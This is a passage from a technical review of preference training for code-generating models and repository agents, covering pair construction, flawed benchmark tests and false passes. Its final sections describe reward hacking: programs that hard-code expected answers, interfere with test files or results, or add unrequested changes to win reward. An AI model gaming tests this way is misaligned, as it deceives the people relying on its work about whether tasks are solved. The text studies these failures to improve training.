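Ordinary DPO on these pairs made the model worse, as one might expect, since the chosen program's probability can fall when two programs are nearly identical. Adding the supervised term did not prevent the drop for this model or for two instruction-tuned ones. Imitating GPT-4o's programs accounted for 11.1 points of Target-DPO's 12.3-point gain. For the instruction-tuned CodeQwen1.5 7B, imitation accounted for 1.8 points of a 4.1-point gain, so the marked lines mattered more there.

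The precise marking seems necessary. When Wu and colleagues included one or two neighbouring lines on each side, the average for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell to 62.9%, slightly below imitation alone. Restricting both the chosen and rejected programs to their changed lines left the model unable to write usable code.

They also tested which failed version to reject:

| Rejected version | Average of seven scores |
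|---|---|
| First | 62.2% |
| Last before the repair | 63.7% |
| Random | 64.4% |

Training on the last failed version, which is usually the closest to correct, beat training on the first by 1.5 points. Choosing a failed version at random did better still, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a greater variety of errors. A program repaired at the first attempt has only one failed version, so the three rules differ only on programs that needed several rounds. The two-point gap between first and random is therefore rather large, though Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

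In a comparison with 10,000 examples, training on repair pairs gave an average benchmark score of 64.1%, and training on pairs from repeated sampling gave 62.3%. About three quarters of that difference came from HumanEval and its extended version. Repair took an estimated 10.4 model calls per task, while sampling often takes 100.

Nechnech and colleagues got much weaker results when they trained other models on the same 59,000 pairs. The table shows how many of the 148 BigCodeBench Hard tasks each model solved. The DPO column gives the results of training each model on pairs from its own rollouts.

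| Starting model | Before | DPO on own pairs | Target-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 | 22 | 16 |

In the original study, Target-DPO raised the number of tasks Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved from 24 to 38 on the version of this benchmark in which the model completes a given function. The new runs do not refute that result, because Nechnech and colleagues trained differently. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, and their learning rate was a twentieth of the original. Their models had also already been instruction-tuned, so there was less to gain from training them to imitate GPT-4o. Still, under equally light training, ordinary pairs from a model's own rollouts worked slightly better than a much larger set of another model's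 repairs.

### Pairs that differ in one block

Focused-DPO, another method from 2025, takes its pairs from ordinary rollouts. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as relying on passing and failing programs that begin and end alike, and concentrating the loss on the part in between. This only works if the model happens to produce such programs, and Ren and colleagues found that weaker models' rollouts have less text in common.

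Their own method, StructureCoder, guarantees the overlap:

1. A parser turns a known correct solution into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and picks out each `if`, `for`, `while` and function block.
2. The developers remove one block. The model sees the code before and after the gap and writes five replacements.
3. Each replacement goes back into the solution, and the test suite runs on the complete program.
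4. The developers pair a failing replacement with the passing one that needs the fewest edits to turn into it.
5. DPO trains only on the tokens of the replacement, starting with the shortest blocks.

If the missing block in program A is the check for odd length, one replacement might test for even length by mistake. The pair then contains only two versions of those two lines, so training on it does not wrongly reward or penalize the code after the gap.

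The nearest-edit rule would be riskier on whole programs. Suppose D, which returns the mean, is the single line `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`. The passing program closest to it in text is B, the one-line lookup table, so the rule would create a pair that prefers B to D. Keeping the surrounding code the same makes such matches less likely.

Ren and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on the 5,000 APPS training problems. The table averages their eight benchmark scores.

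| Size | None | DPO | Focused-DPO | StructureCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 38.7% | 41.7% | 41.4% | 43.2% |
| 3B | 46.5% | 47.3% | 48.0% | 48.9% |
| 7B | 52.5% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.7% |

StructureCoder gets several pairs from each problem, so it trains on more examples than ordinary DPO does. Ren and colleagues found in ablations on the 1.5B model that these extra pairs helped. When they instead gave ordinary DPO the same number of examples by repeating its pairs for more epochs, the average fell to 36.9%, below the untrained model's.

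Removing randomly chosen stretches of code instead of whole blocks lowered the average to 41.6%, about the same as ordinary DPO. Training on the blocks in random order made almost no difference (43.1%). Extending the loss to the code after the gap lowered the average by only 0.4 points, but the LiveCodeBench score fell from 10.8% to 8.2%.

StructureCoder needs a correct solution for every task and a model that can fill gaps in code, an ability that many models lose during instruction tuning. The model also doesn't write the code around the gap, so each pair contains a mistake the model made in a program it might never have written.

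### The model's own rollouts or another model's

The argument for on-policy pairs is that they contain mistakes the model itself makes. In *PLUM*, Zhang and colleagues tested this with KTO, which trains on single labelled rollouts rather than pairs. They kept the procedure fixed and changed which model wrote the programs. The scores are averages over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions.

| Model in training | Before | Own rollouts | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's | DeepSeek-Coder 33B's | Own passes, artificial failures |
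|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 76.8% | 79.3% | 78.4% | 79.0% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder Instruct | 71.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 69.4% |
| MagiCoder-DS | 66.1% | 70.9% | 68.4% | 67.0% | 61.2% |
| MagiCoder-S-DS | 71.9% | 76.0% | 75.8% | 73.8% | 71.6% |

Every model did best when trained on its own rollouts, although the margin was sometimes only 0.2 or 0.3 points, and training on another model's rollouts was still better than no training. Miao and colleagues, who did use pairs, also found that a model's own rollouts worked better. For three of the four models, programs from the stronger sources, with 22 and 33 billion parameters, helped less than programs from sources with 1.3 and 1.5 billion. Perhaps a much stronger model's mistakes are too different from those of the model being trained.

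The last column, which covers artificial failures, is the most informative. Zhang and colleagues made these failures by automatically altering correct rollouts, for example by swapping arguments, negating a condition or shifting a loop boundary by one. The results are near misses with a known fault, yet training on them left all four models worse than before. One reason may be that the models would seldom make such mistakes. Another may be that some of the "failures" were correct, because the procedure checks only whether the altered program is valid Python, and some changes, such as swapping the arguments of `max(a, b)`, have no effect.

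Nechnech and colleagues ran a similar test on DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, training it on rollouts from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B instead of its own for the same tasks. With KTO, the model solved 17 BigCodeBench Hard tasks instead of 18, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 12.7% to 11.2%. With function labels, it solved 18 tasks instead of 19, and its LiveCodeBench score fell less, from 13.1% to 12.7%. HumanEval scores rose slightly under both methods. A difference of one task is not much evidence by itself, but the declines on the harder benchmarks are consistent with *PLUM*.

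Even a model's own rollouts become outdated as it trains, so Zhang and colleagues tried rebuilding the data from the updated model and tested the result on LeetCode problems. For CodeQwen1.5, this raised the DPO score from 36.7% to 37.2% and the KTO score from 35.6% to 37.2%. For MagiCoder-DS, it raised the DPO score from 22.2% to 23.3% and left the KTO score unchanged. The percentages suggest a test set of 180 problems, in which case the largest gain was three problems.

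Most of Target-DPO's gain for the base model came from imitating GPT-4o's programs, and a stronger model's code is useful to imitate. Its large gains therefore only seem to contradict the points above, which concern how a model learns which of its own habits to drop.

### Choosing pairs by a score

Nechnech and colleagues use their function tests to choose rollouts as well as to label functions. They keep one passing and one failing program from eight rollouts. They favor a passing program whose functions all pass their own tests, and a failing program with a mix of passing and failing functions.

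In the median task, this ranking would probably select the pair A over C. B would rank below A because its stored answers would fail on the new inputs in the function tests. C sorts correctly and then picks the wrong element, which is the mixture they look for. F would rank low because the function tests use small inputs, which it handles correctly. The ranking thus guards against both a false pass and a false fail, but it requires writing tests for every function. Their ablations do not compare it with a random draw, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

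Other scores need more care. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* argues that a score that is good at picking the best candidate does not necessarily give good pairs. Suppose a score ranks A first and F last because F was slow. That is good enough for selecting an answer, because A is correct, but best-against-worst selection now produces the pair A over F. A pair also depends on the bottom of the ranking, where the score may never have been checked. The same caution applies to *DSTC*, which uses the model's own tests to determine both ends of its ranking.

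Two general studies from 2026, neither of which used code tests, examined whether careful selection is worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing pairs for online DPO on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. One chose pairs at random. The other first selected the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the model's implied reward. Learned judges labelled the pairs.

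Careful selection did not consistently raise how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and it made each cycle take about 20 times as long. It helped in one fragile case. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, with very large differences between runs, while careful selection left it unchanged. Oh and colleagues list code generation among the areas where their finding still needs checking.

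Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They derive a criterion for choosing the pairs that best help estimate the parameters that matter for the final model, and prove upper and lower bounds on how far DPO trained on those pairs falls short of the best achievable model. On film reviews and dialogue data, their selections needed fewer labels than common heuristics. The two results are compatible because Oh and colleagues tested one heuristic during training, while Han and colleagues choose pairs before labelling begins.

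Han and colleagues also address a different problem from the one developers of coding models face. They assume that answers are easy to generate and human labels are expensive. With tests, running each program once labels every pair, so there is no need to limit the number of labels. Han and colleagues also assume that labels on close pairs are partly random, so that repeated comparisons average out the errors. Repeating a test with a wrong expected answer doesn't correct its error.

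### Near misses against wide gaps

The evidence from code tends to favour pairs in which the two programs are fairly similar. Rejecting the last failed version worked better than rejecting the first, code that does not run worked poorly as the rejected program, and StructureCoder, which uses pairs with small differences, beat ordinary DPO at all three model sizes. But it also seems to matter that the mistake is one the model makes itself, which the artificial failures were not, and that the loss does not spread over all the text the two programs share, as it did when ordinary DPO was used on the repair pairs.

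Close pairs also carry a greater risk of wrong labels, because correct programs that fail usually fail only one test. Suppose a suite has 20 tests, each of which fails a correct program by chance 1% of the time. Suppose also that half the sampled programs are correct, and that a fifth of the wrong ones have a bug that only one test catches. Then about 15% of all failing programs are correct, but among those that failed exactly one test, the share is 50%. If a developer always used one of these as the rejected program, half the pairs would train the model to prefer one correct program to another.

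Repeating the failed tests once reduces that 50% to about 1%, which makes near misses usable when the failures are random. Repetition doesn't help if one of the 20 tests has a wrong expected answer. Every correct program then scores 19 out of 20 on every run, any program that passes all 20 is wrong, and using near misses as the rejected programs means rejecting the correct ones. Using the lowest scorer would at least reject a program that is probably wrong, although the preferred program would be wrong too. Where developers cannot check the tests against a trusted solution, it is safer to reject a program picked at random from those that run but fail.

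## What changes when the attempt is a long session in a real code base?

A software agent is a language model that works in an existing code base, or repository, by issuing commands. Its rollout is a whole session. At each step, the model writes reasoning and an action, such as a search, an edit or a test run, and the environment returns an observation, such as a file's contents or an error message. In *SEAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected sessions that averaged about 41 steps and 20,000 tokens.

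The tests grade only the final code from the session. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, takes its tasks from bug reports and feature requests ("issues") that developers have already resolved on GitHub. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and must pass after the fix. The other set passes on the original code and must still pass afterward, which shows that the fix has broken nothing else. The agent sees neither set, and the session fails if any test in either set fails.

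Repeated attempts at such tasks often all pass or all fail, which leaves no preference pair. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the model GLM-5.1 attempt 300 issues five times each. It solved 37 issues every time and failed 212 every time, which left 51 (17%) with both a pass and a fail. About 19.5% of all sessions passed. If every issue had had that success rate, two thirds of them would have yielded a pair, so the shortfall comes from how much real issues vary in difficulty.

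### One verdict for forty steps

Suppose a repository contains program C, the median function that ignores even-length lists, and an issue reports the bug. In session G, the agent finds the function, reproduces the error, adds the missing check and runs the existing tests. In session H, the agent takes the same first two steps but then edits the page that displays the median instead of the function. G passes, and H fails because of that one edit.

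DPO on the pair G over H uses the log-ratio of each whole session τ:

$$h(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here *a_t* is the text that the model wrote at step *t*, and *s_t* is everything before it. Developers leave the observations out of the sum. Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a model trained on observations learns to invent the output of its tools.

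Training pushes down the probability of every step of H with the same weight, including the sensible search and the reproduction of the bug. If both sessions opened identically, the upward and downward pushes on the shared steps would cancel, as they do for two programs that begin alike, but two independent sessions usually differ in wording from the first step.

Length makes this worse. Suppose the model wrote 5,000 tokens in H, and training makes each of them 1% less probable. The gap between the sessions then grows by about 50. With β at 0.1, the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.007, and training on it nearly stops. Tiny changes spread over the whole session can therefore bring the loss close to zero while the decision to edit the wrong file stays almost as likely as before.

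A single session can contain both good and bad stretches. Wei (2026), in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, divided sessions into phases by having agents state their current explanation of the bug whenever they changed it, and a language model judged each phase. Of the 522 sessions with more than one phase, 355 (68%) contained phases with different verdicts.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem when every token gets the score of its whole rollout. *FC-SWE* (2026) scores tokens this way except in malformed messages, such as invalid tool calls, whose tokens get a fixed penalty of −5 whether or not the session succeeded.

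### Training on whole sessions

Pairs of whole sessions can still improve a capable agent. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, first trained models to imitate successful sessions by a stronger model, GLM-4.5. They then sampled new sessions from these models and GLM-4.5 on R2E-Gym, a collection of 4,578 repository tasks. They paired sessions on the same task by their test results. For KTO, they labelled individual sessions as good or bad.

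Their loss adds a reward for variety. The model that minimises it gives a session *y* the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma/\zeta}\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\zeta\big)$$

Standard DPO corresponds to γ = ζ, which preserves the reference model's preferences among equally good sessions. Yu and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and ζ to 0.11. If one correct session is 100 times as probable as another under the reference model, these settings reduce the ratio to about 66. They say this helps the model retain several correct approaches, although the formula also narrows the gaps in probability between equally bad sessions.

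The table shows the share of tasks each model resolved in one attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that software engineers checked. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Model | Before | After imitation | Then DPO | Then KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 7.1% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7% | 43.8% | 49.8% | 51.6% |
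| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 51.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 53.5% |

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, multi-turn DPO without the variety term also beat imitation, so some of the gain comes from the session pairs. Adding the term improved results further, and the improvement was larger when the agent made up to 16 attempts and a selector chose among them.

Two features of the set-up probably limited what the models learned. Memory limits restricted training to 18,000 tokens per session, while the agents could use up to 131,072 at test time, so the loss could leave out the decisive edit in a long session. When the preferred session in a pair comes from GLM-4.5, the teacher, and the rejected one from the student, the student can also lower the loss by copying the teacher's style.

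Yu and colleagues also conclude that preference training can be more effective than online reinforcement learning. With 16 attempts, their best run resolved 60.4% of the tasks, compared with 58.8% for DeepSWE, an agent trained with reinforcement learning. The difference is eight tasks, and the two agents started from different models, so the comparison doesn't establish which training method is more effective.

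### Pairs of steps from the same state

The alternative is to compare two next steps from the same point in a session. SEAlign finds such points among sessions that already exist:

1. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and similar models attempt each task many times, and the tests mark each session 1 or 0.
2. The developers merge identical opening steps, so that the sessions for one task form a tree that branches wherever they diverge.
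3. Each step gets a score, the share of sessions passing through it that succeeded.
4. If two steps with the same parent differ by more than 0.5, they become a pair. The shared history serves as the prompt, and only the two steps enter the DPO loss.

Suppose ten sessions on the median issue start with the same steps. Five then edit the median function, and four of those pass. The other five edit the display page, and one passes. The two edits score 0.8 and 0.2, so the pair teaches the model which file to edit but doesn't teach it to change the earlier search.

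Scores based on few sessions are unreliable. About 21% of the SEAlign sessions passed. At that rate, even if the choice of step made no difference, the scores of two branches with one session each would differ by more than 0.5 a third of the time. With two sessions each, they would differ by that much about 6% of the time. With one session per branch, the pair marks the first step at which a passing and a failing session diverged, and the mistake may have come twenty steps later.

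Zhang and colleagues obtained 983 pairs from 186 tasks and 3,168 sessions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate successful sessions and then ran DPO on these pairs, raising its score on SWE-bench Verified from 2.8% to 21.8%. The next table shows their ablations on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks.

| Training | Resolved | Sessions that changed no code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 50.3% |
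| Imitation only | 13.0% | 22.0% |
| Step pairs only | 10.7% | 24.3% |
| Imitation, then step pairs | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| Whole-session pairs | 5.3% | 41.3% |

Whole-session pairs did far worse than step pairs here, yet they helped in the study by Yu and colleagues. The difference may come from the starting models. The Qwen model here could barely operate the agent software, and half its sessions ended without an edit. Qwen3-Coder-30B, the model in the Yu study, already resolved 43.8% of the Verified tasks before preference training. Training on whole-session pairs penalises every correct command in a failed session, which does more harm to a model that still has to learn the basic actions.

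Much of SEAlign's gain also seems to come from skill with one tool set. In AutoCodeRover, a different agent framework, the trained model resolved only 5.7% of the Lite tasks, up from 2.0%. Adding 50% more data from the model's own sessions did not help (16.3%).

Running the tests takes the most computing time. Validating one session took nearly five minutes on a 16-processor server, so validating all 3,168 one after another would take about 11 days.

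Verma describes a procedure for web agents that does not need a final verdict. A checker marks each step as pass or fail, and the developers group steps by page address, a fingerprint of the page's contents, and the goal. They then pair every passing action in a group with every failing one. Verma cites work on another method, TGPO, in which the success rate fell by about 6.5% when developers paired whole sessions instead.

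This procedure is harder to apply in code bases, partly because individual steps are harder to check. A checker can verify that a form field should say "High" and not "Low", but judging whether opening a certain file was a mistake is much harder. Matching states are also rarer, because a repository agent's next step depends on everything it has read as well as on the current files. Li and colleagues had two language models compare the most similar passing and failing sessions for 43 of their 51 mixed issues. One model found a fork with comparable alternatives in 26 cases and the other in 31, but they agreed on only 20.

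Developers can create forks deliberately if they can restore a saved state. In SWE-Trail, the collector pauses a session at a promising point, restores two copies of the workspace, and runs a different action in each for a few steps. A language model then picks the route with the better evidence, and the agent continues from there. This extra work used 307 million tokens over 1,500 sessions, 16% of the total. One route made clearly better progress in 40.7% of the sessions, so each usable comparison took about half a million tokens, roughly half what an ordinary session uses.

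Li and colleagues did supervised training on the selected routes only. Compared with picking routes at random, picking them by evidence raised the trained model's average score by 0.9 points on one benchmark and 1.2 on another, although the ranges of individual runs overlapped. The discarded route could serve as the rejected half of a pair, but its label would depend on a model's judgment. To label the pair by tests, developers would have to run both routes to completion. With *n* continuations of each, one pair could require up to 2*n* sessions.

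*Davinci-Tool* (2026) applies this to agents that use software tools outside code repositories. Its 1,150 pairs come from environments that can return to an earlier state. The outcomes of the full continuations determine the labels, but the DPO loss includes only the turns where the continuations diverge.

A model may not learn from a preference pair even when both options start from the same point in a session. Wei trained a 27-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,551 such pairs, each comparing two possible explanations of a bug. Execution results confirmed 726 of the labels, and a language model supplied the other 1,825.

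DPO training changed none of the model's choices on 91 held-out comparisons with deliberately tempting wrong answers. On 60 that resembled the training pairs, it corrected four choices, too few to rule out chance. The model resolved 14 of 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks both before and after DPO. Wei suspects that the training pairs were too uniform, because one family of generators wrote most of them. The updates were also small. On the 91 comparisons, the typical gap between the two candidates' log-probabilities was 18.89, and DPO typically moved it by 1.40.

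Training a small critic may be easier than training the coding agent itself. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and applies DPO to a 4-billion-parameter critic that comments on the agent's work. Training the critic on pairs of critiques raised the resolved rates of six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified by 0.6 to 5.0 points compared with supervised training alone.

### How often repository tests are wrong

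All the outcome-based labels above are reliable only if the tests can identify a correct patch. Repository tests are poorly suited to this because developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the task description omits.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. For example, one task is to make the code-checking tool pylint read Python type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working patch that uses any other name fails at the import. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour beyond what was described. For example, the tests for one task from the mathematics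 library SymPy check fixes for three bugs when only one is described.

These were the hardest tasks, so 59.4% overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks the audit found make up about 16% of all 500, but it did not cover the other 362.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The company had recommended this harder benchmark as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 tasks (27.4%) broken. Five engineers per task, working separately, found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity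 or overly narrow tests.

Most of these flaws cause tests to reject correct patches. Tests that accept incomplete fixes were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Both figures could be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

The grading environment can also reject correct work. Ding and colleagues tested offline graders that store only the software packages the reference solution needs. On tasks selected because the reference solution changes a package version, such a grader rejected 6 of 15 patches that the official evaluation had accepted. All six passed once the grader had the packages they used, so it had in effect penalised them for differing from the reference.

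### What these errors do to the pairs

If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, the share of bad pairs will differ from 30%, because the kind of flaw affects whether a task yields a pair. If the tests require a name the model can't guess, every session fails and DPO has no pair to train on. Tests that are too lax let more sessions pass, which makes the task more likely to yield a pair.

Suppose developers sample eight sessions for each of 1,000 tasks and draw one preference pair from every task that has both a passing and a failing session. Each session has a 20% chance of producing a correct patch. Strict tests accept one in ten correct patches and no wrong ones, while lax tests accept every correct patch and half the wrong ones. A pair is spoiled if its chosen patch is wrong or its rejected patch is correct.

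| Tests | Tasks | Sessions that pass | Pairs | Spoiled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 700 | 20% | 583 | 0 |
| Too strict | 250 | 2% | 37 | 7 |
| Too lax | 50 | 60% | 49 | 33 |

About 6% of the pairs are spoiled, and most come from the 50 tasks with lax tests. With 100 lax tasks and 200 strict ones, which is closer to the engineers' figures, the share rises to 10%. The acceptance rates are invented, and training collections may contain more or fewer flawed tasks than these benchmarks. But the pattern holds whenever strict tests reject nearly everything, which suggests developers building pairs should look for lax tests first.

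KTO loses this protection if developers keep the tasks that every session failed. The strict tests would then label 360 of the 1,600 correct sessions (more than a fifth) "bad".

Step pairs can focus training on a systematic error. Suppose sessions on the pylint task diverge where the agent names its new function. Those that choose `get_annotation` mostly pass, and those that choose another name all fail. SEAlign would mark the name as the critical decision and train the model on that alone, whereas a whole-session pair would spread the same mistaken lesson over forty steps. Developers can avoid this error by stating the required names in the task, as *DSTC* does with function names.

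## Which choices teach the model to pass the tests without solving the task?

How many chosen programs are wrong depends on the model's true success rate *p* on the task and on the chance *a* that a wrong program passes the suite. Assume that correct programs always pass. A share *p* of all rollouts then pass because they are correct, and a share (1 − *p*)*a* pass although they are wrong. The share of false passes among the chosen programs is therefore

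$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{p+(1-p)\,a}$$

| Success rate *p* | False passes, *a* = 0.05 | False passes, *a* = 0.005 | Rollouts until one passes, *a* = 0.05 | Rollouts until one is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 4% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 71% | 20% | 14.5 | 50 |

Models write many more wrong programs for hard tasks than for easy ones, although each wrong program is no more likely to pass the tests. Developers who keep sampling a hard task until a program passes will usually end up with a wrong one.

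Sampling more programs per task can make a dataset worse. Suppose a model solves half of 1,000 tasks 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Developers draw one pair from each task that has both a pass and a fail. With eight samples per task, about 496 of the easier tasks and 218 of the hard ones yield a pair, and a quarter of the chosen programs are wrong. With 100 samples, almost every task yields a pair, and 38% of the chosen programs are wrong. *Seed-Coder* sampled hundreds of answers per prompt and concentrated on hard examples, the conditions in which the rate of false passes matters most.

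The formula treats *a* as the same for every task. Competition problems seem to fit this roughly, since He and colleagues found a much higher share of wrong programs among the passes on the hardest problems, but repository tasks may not. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from GitHub. It examined 1,854 passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model and counted a patch as a false pass only if two language models judged it wrong and a test run confirmed that it broke something. False passes made up 26% of the patches overall and between 19% and 36% at each level of difficulty.

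If 5% of wrong patches passed the tests on every task, false passes would make up 37% of all passes on tasks where one attempt in eight passes, and less than 1% where seven in eight pass. For the share to be 26% in both groups, about 4% of wrong patches must pass on the hard tasks and about 65% on the easy ones. That is plausible, because a wrong patch for an easy task is often nearly right. If the share is the same in both groups, dropping the hard tasks would not remove the false passes from such a collection.

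Hard repository tasks are also more likely to have tests that reject correct fixes. In a sample of the original SWE-Gym tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A patch that passes one of these tests may have matched a detail that isn't in the issue. Zhang and colleagues counted 40 attempts at one task during reinforcement learning. Thirty made the requested change but received no reward, and the only rewarded attempt went beyond the request. A preference pair built from these attempts would teach the model to add unrequested changes.

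### What a false pass costs

The best measurement of the harm from training on incorrect programs comes from fine-tuning without preference pairs. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 1,300 programs it had written for introductory APPS problems. They kept the tasks and the number of programs fixed and replaced some of the correct programs with ones that failed at least one test. They measured gains in percentage points on 470 held-out problems and averaged them over 23 training seeds.

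| Wrong programs in the set | Gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.4 |
| 12.5% | 6.3 |
| 25% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 75% | 1.9 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. If the same held for pairs, a chosen side with 71% false passes would lose about 71% of its value. Real false passes may do less harm than the incorrect programs here, since they have passed a test suite and are probably closer to correct.

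More sampling helped only when the filter was strict. Raising rollouts per task from 8 to 32 added 1.6 points when the filter required every test to pass. When the filter accepted programs that passed at least half the tests but not all, the same increase added 0.3 points, which could be chance.

In the same study, hiding three quarters of the correct programs from the filter did no measurable harm, as long as the number of training examples stayed the same. This result may not hold for preference pairs, because a filter only leaves out a correct program that was wrongly marked as failing, whereas a pair can put it on the rejected side. When Zhou and colleagues switched to GRPO, which also penalises failures, marking a quarter of the correct programs as failing lowered the true score of the model's own training rollouts from 0.70 to 0.61.

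### Several rounds of sampling and training

Developers who rebuild their pairs from the updated model repeat the selection in every round. The tests push correct programs and false passes up together and push failures down, and nothing in the results favours a correct program over a false pass. Suppose that each round triples the odds of every passing program against every failing one. A task with *p* = 0.02 and *a* = 0.05 then develops like this:

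| After round | Correct | False pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 93% |
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 82% |
| 3 | 19% | 47% | 33% |
| 5 | 27% | 67% | 5% |

The pass rate climbs from 7% to 95%, but the success rate cannot exceed 29%, the share of correct programs among those that passed at first. The tests have not changed, but *a* also rises, from 5% to 93%, because most of the wrong programs the model still writes now pass them.

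Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that correct programs eventually prevail, but it assumes that errors are random. It does not cover false passes on a fixed test suite, where an incorrect program that passes once will pass every time. Their analysis of GRPO also predicts that the correct approach that is most probable at the start eventually displaces the others. Since the tests reward a false pass as much as a correct program, the same process could favour the most common false pass on a hard task.

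The table treats each task separately, but training on one task also changes the model's behaviour on others. Special-casing, or storing the expected answers, works the same way on every task, while correct solutions to different tasks use different algorithms. If the model generalises special-casing from one task to others, it could spread faster than the table implies.

With strict tests, repeated rounds can work well. In the APPS experiment, a second round of fine-tuning added 2.6 points, and the number of training problems with at least one passing program grew from 527 to 660. With weak filters, scores can fall sharply. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that a model's HumanEval score fell from 45.1% to 4.9% over five rounds of plain self-training, and that one round with a filter that only checks whether code compiles lowered it to 14.6%. The paper also trains on the model's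 own output rather than on pairs, so the drop includes any harm that self-training does apart from false passes.

### Careless code, special-casing and interference

A false pass can arise in three ways:

- Careless code uses a general method but misses a case. Program C, which ignores even-length lists, passes any suite that contains only odd ones.
- Special-casing covers only the known inputs, as program B does.
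- Interference changes the tests, the files they rely on or the way results are recorded, so that the suite reports a pass whatever the program computes.

Failing extra tests does not show whether a program cheats or has an ordinary bug. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of each. One program adds up time intervals and passes the visible tests but would go wrong on overlapping intervals, which the paper classifies as an ordinary bug. The other compares its input with the two lists in the visible tests and returns the stored answer for each, which the paper classifies as cheating. The difference matters for training because a model that imitates the first program still learns something about adding up intervals.

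All three kinds of false pass have turned up in training data selected by running tests. Khalifa and colleagues found interference in their data, where some solutions had passed because they altered the test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines 873 sessions from the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. In 19.4% of them, the patch behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the issue describes, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. One loaded only 400 of 589 components, and another recognised the exact path that the test checks. No person reviewed the labels, and a second model put the share of wrong fixes higher.

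Different choices in building the pairs encourage different kinds of false pass:

| Choice | What it mainly encourages | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few tests, or many similar ones | Careless code | No test covers the missed case |
| Tests visible in the prompt | Special-casing | The model can copy the expected answers |
| Hard tasks with many rollouts | All three | Correct programs are rare among the passes |
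| Faster program wins a tie | Special-casing | A lookup usually takes less time than a computation |
| Credit for merely running | Careless code and fixed outputs | An honest attempt that crashes loses to a program that does nothing useful |
| Test files that the model can edit | Interference | Changing the test can be easier than solving the task |

The number of tests is a poor guide to a suite's strength. When He and colleagues randomly removed 60% of the official tests for 500 competition problems, precision fell by only 0.6 points, evidently because most of those tests checked the same things. The same cut to the team's own, more varied tests lowered precision by 5.9 points.

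Visible tests change what models write even without further training. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports that models consistently adapted their code to a test suite in the prompt, even when told not to, and occasionally copied parts of the tests into their programs. Training can strengthen this behavior, as it did when Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues rewarded programs for passing tests that were all shown in the prompt.

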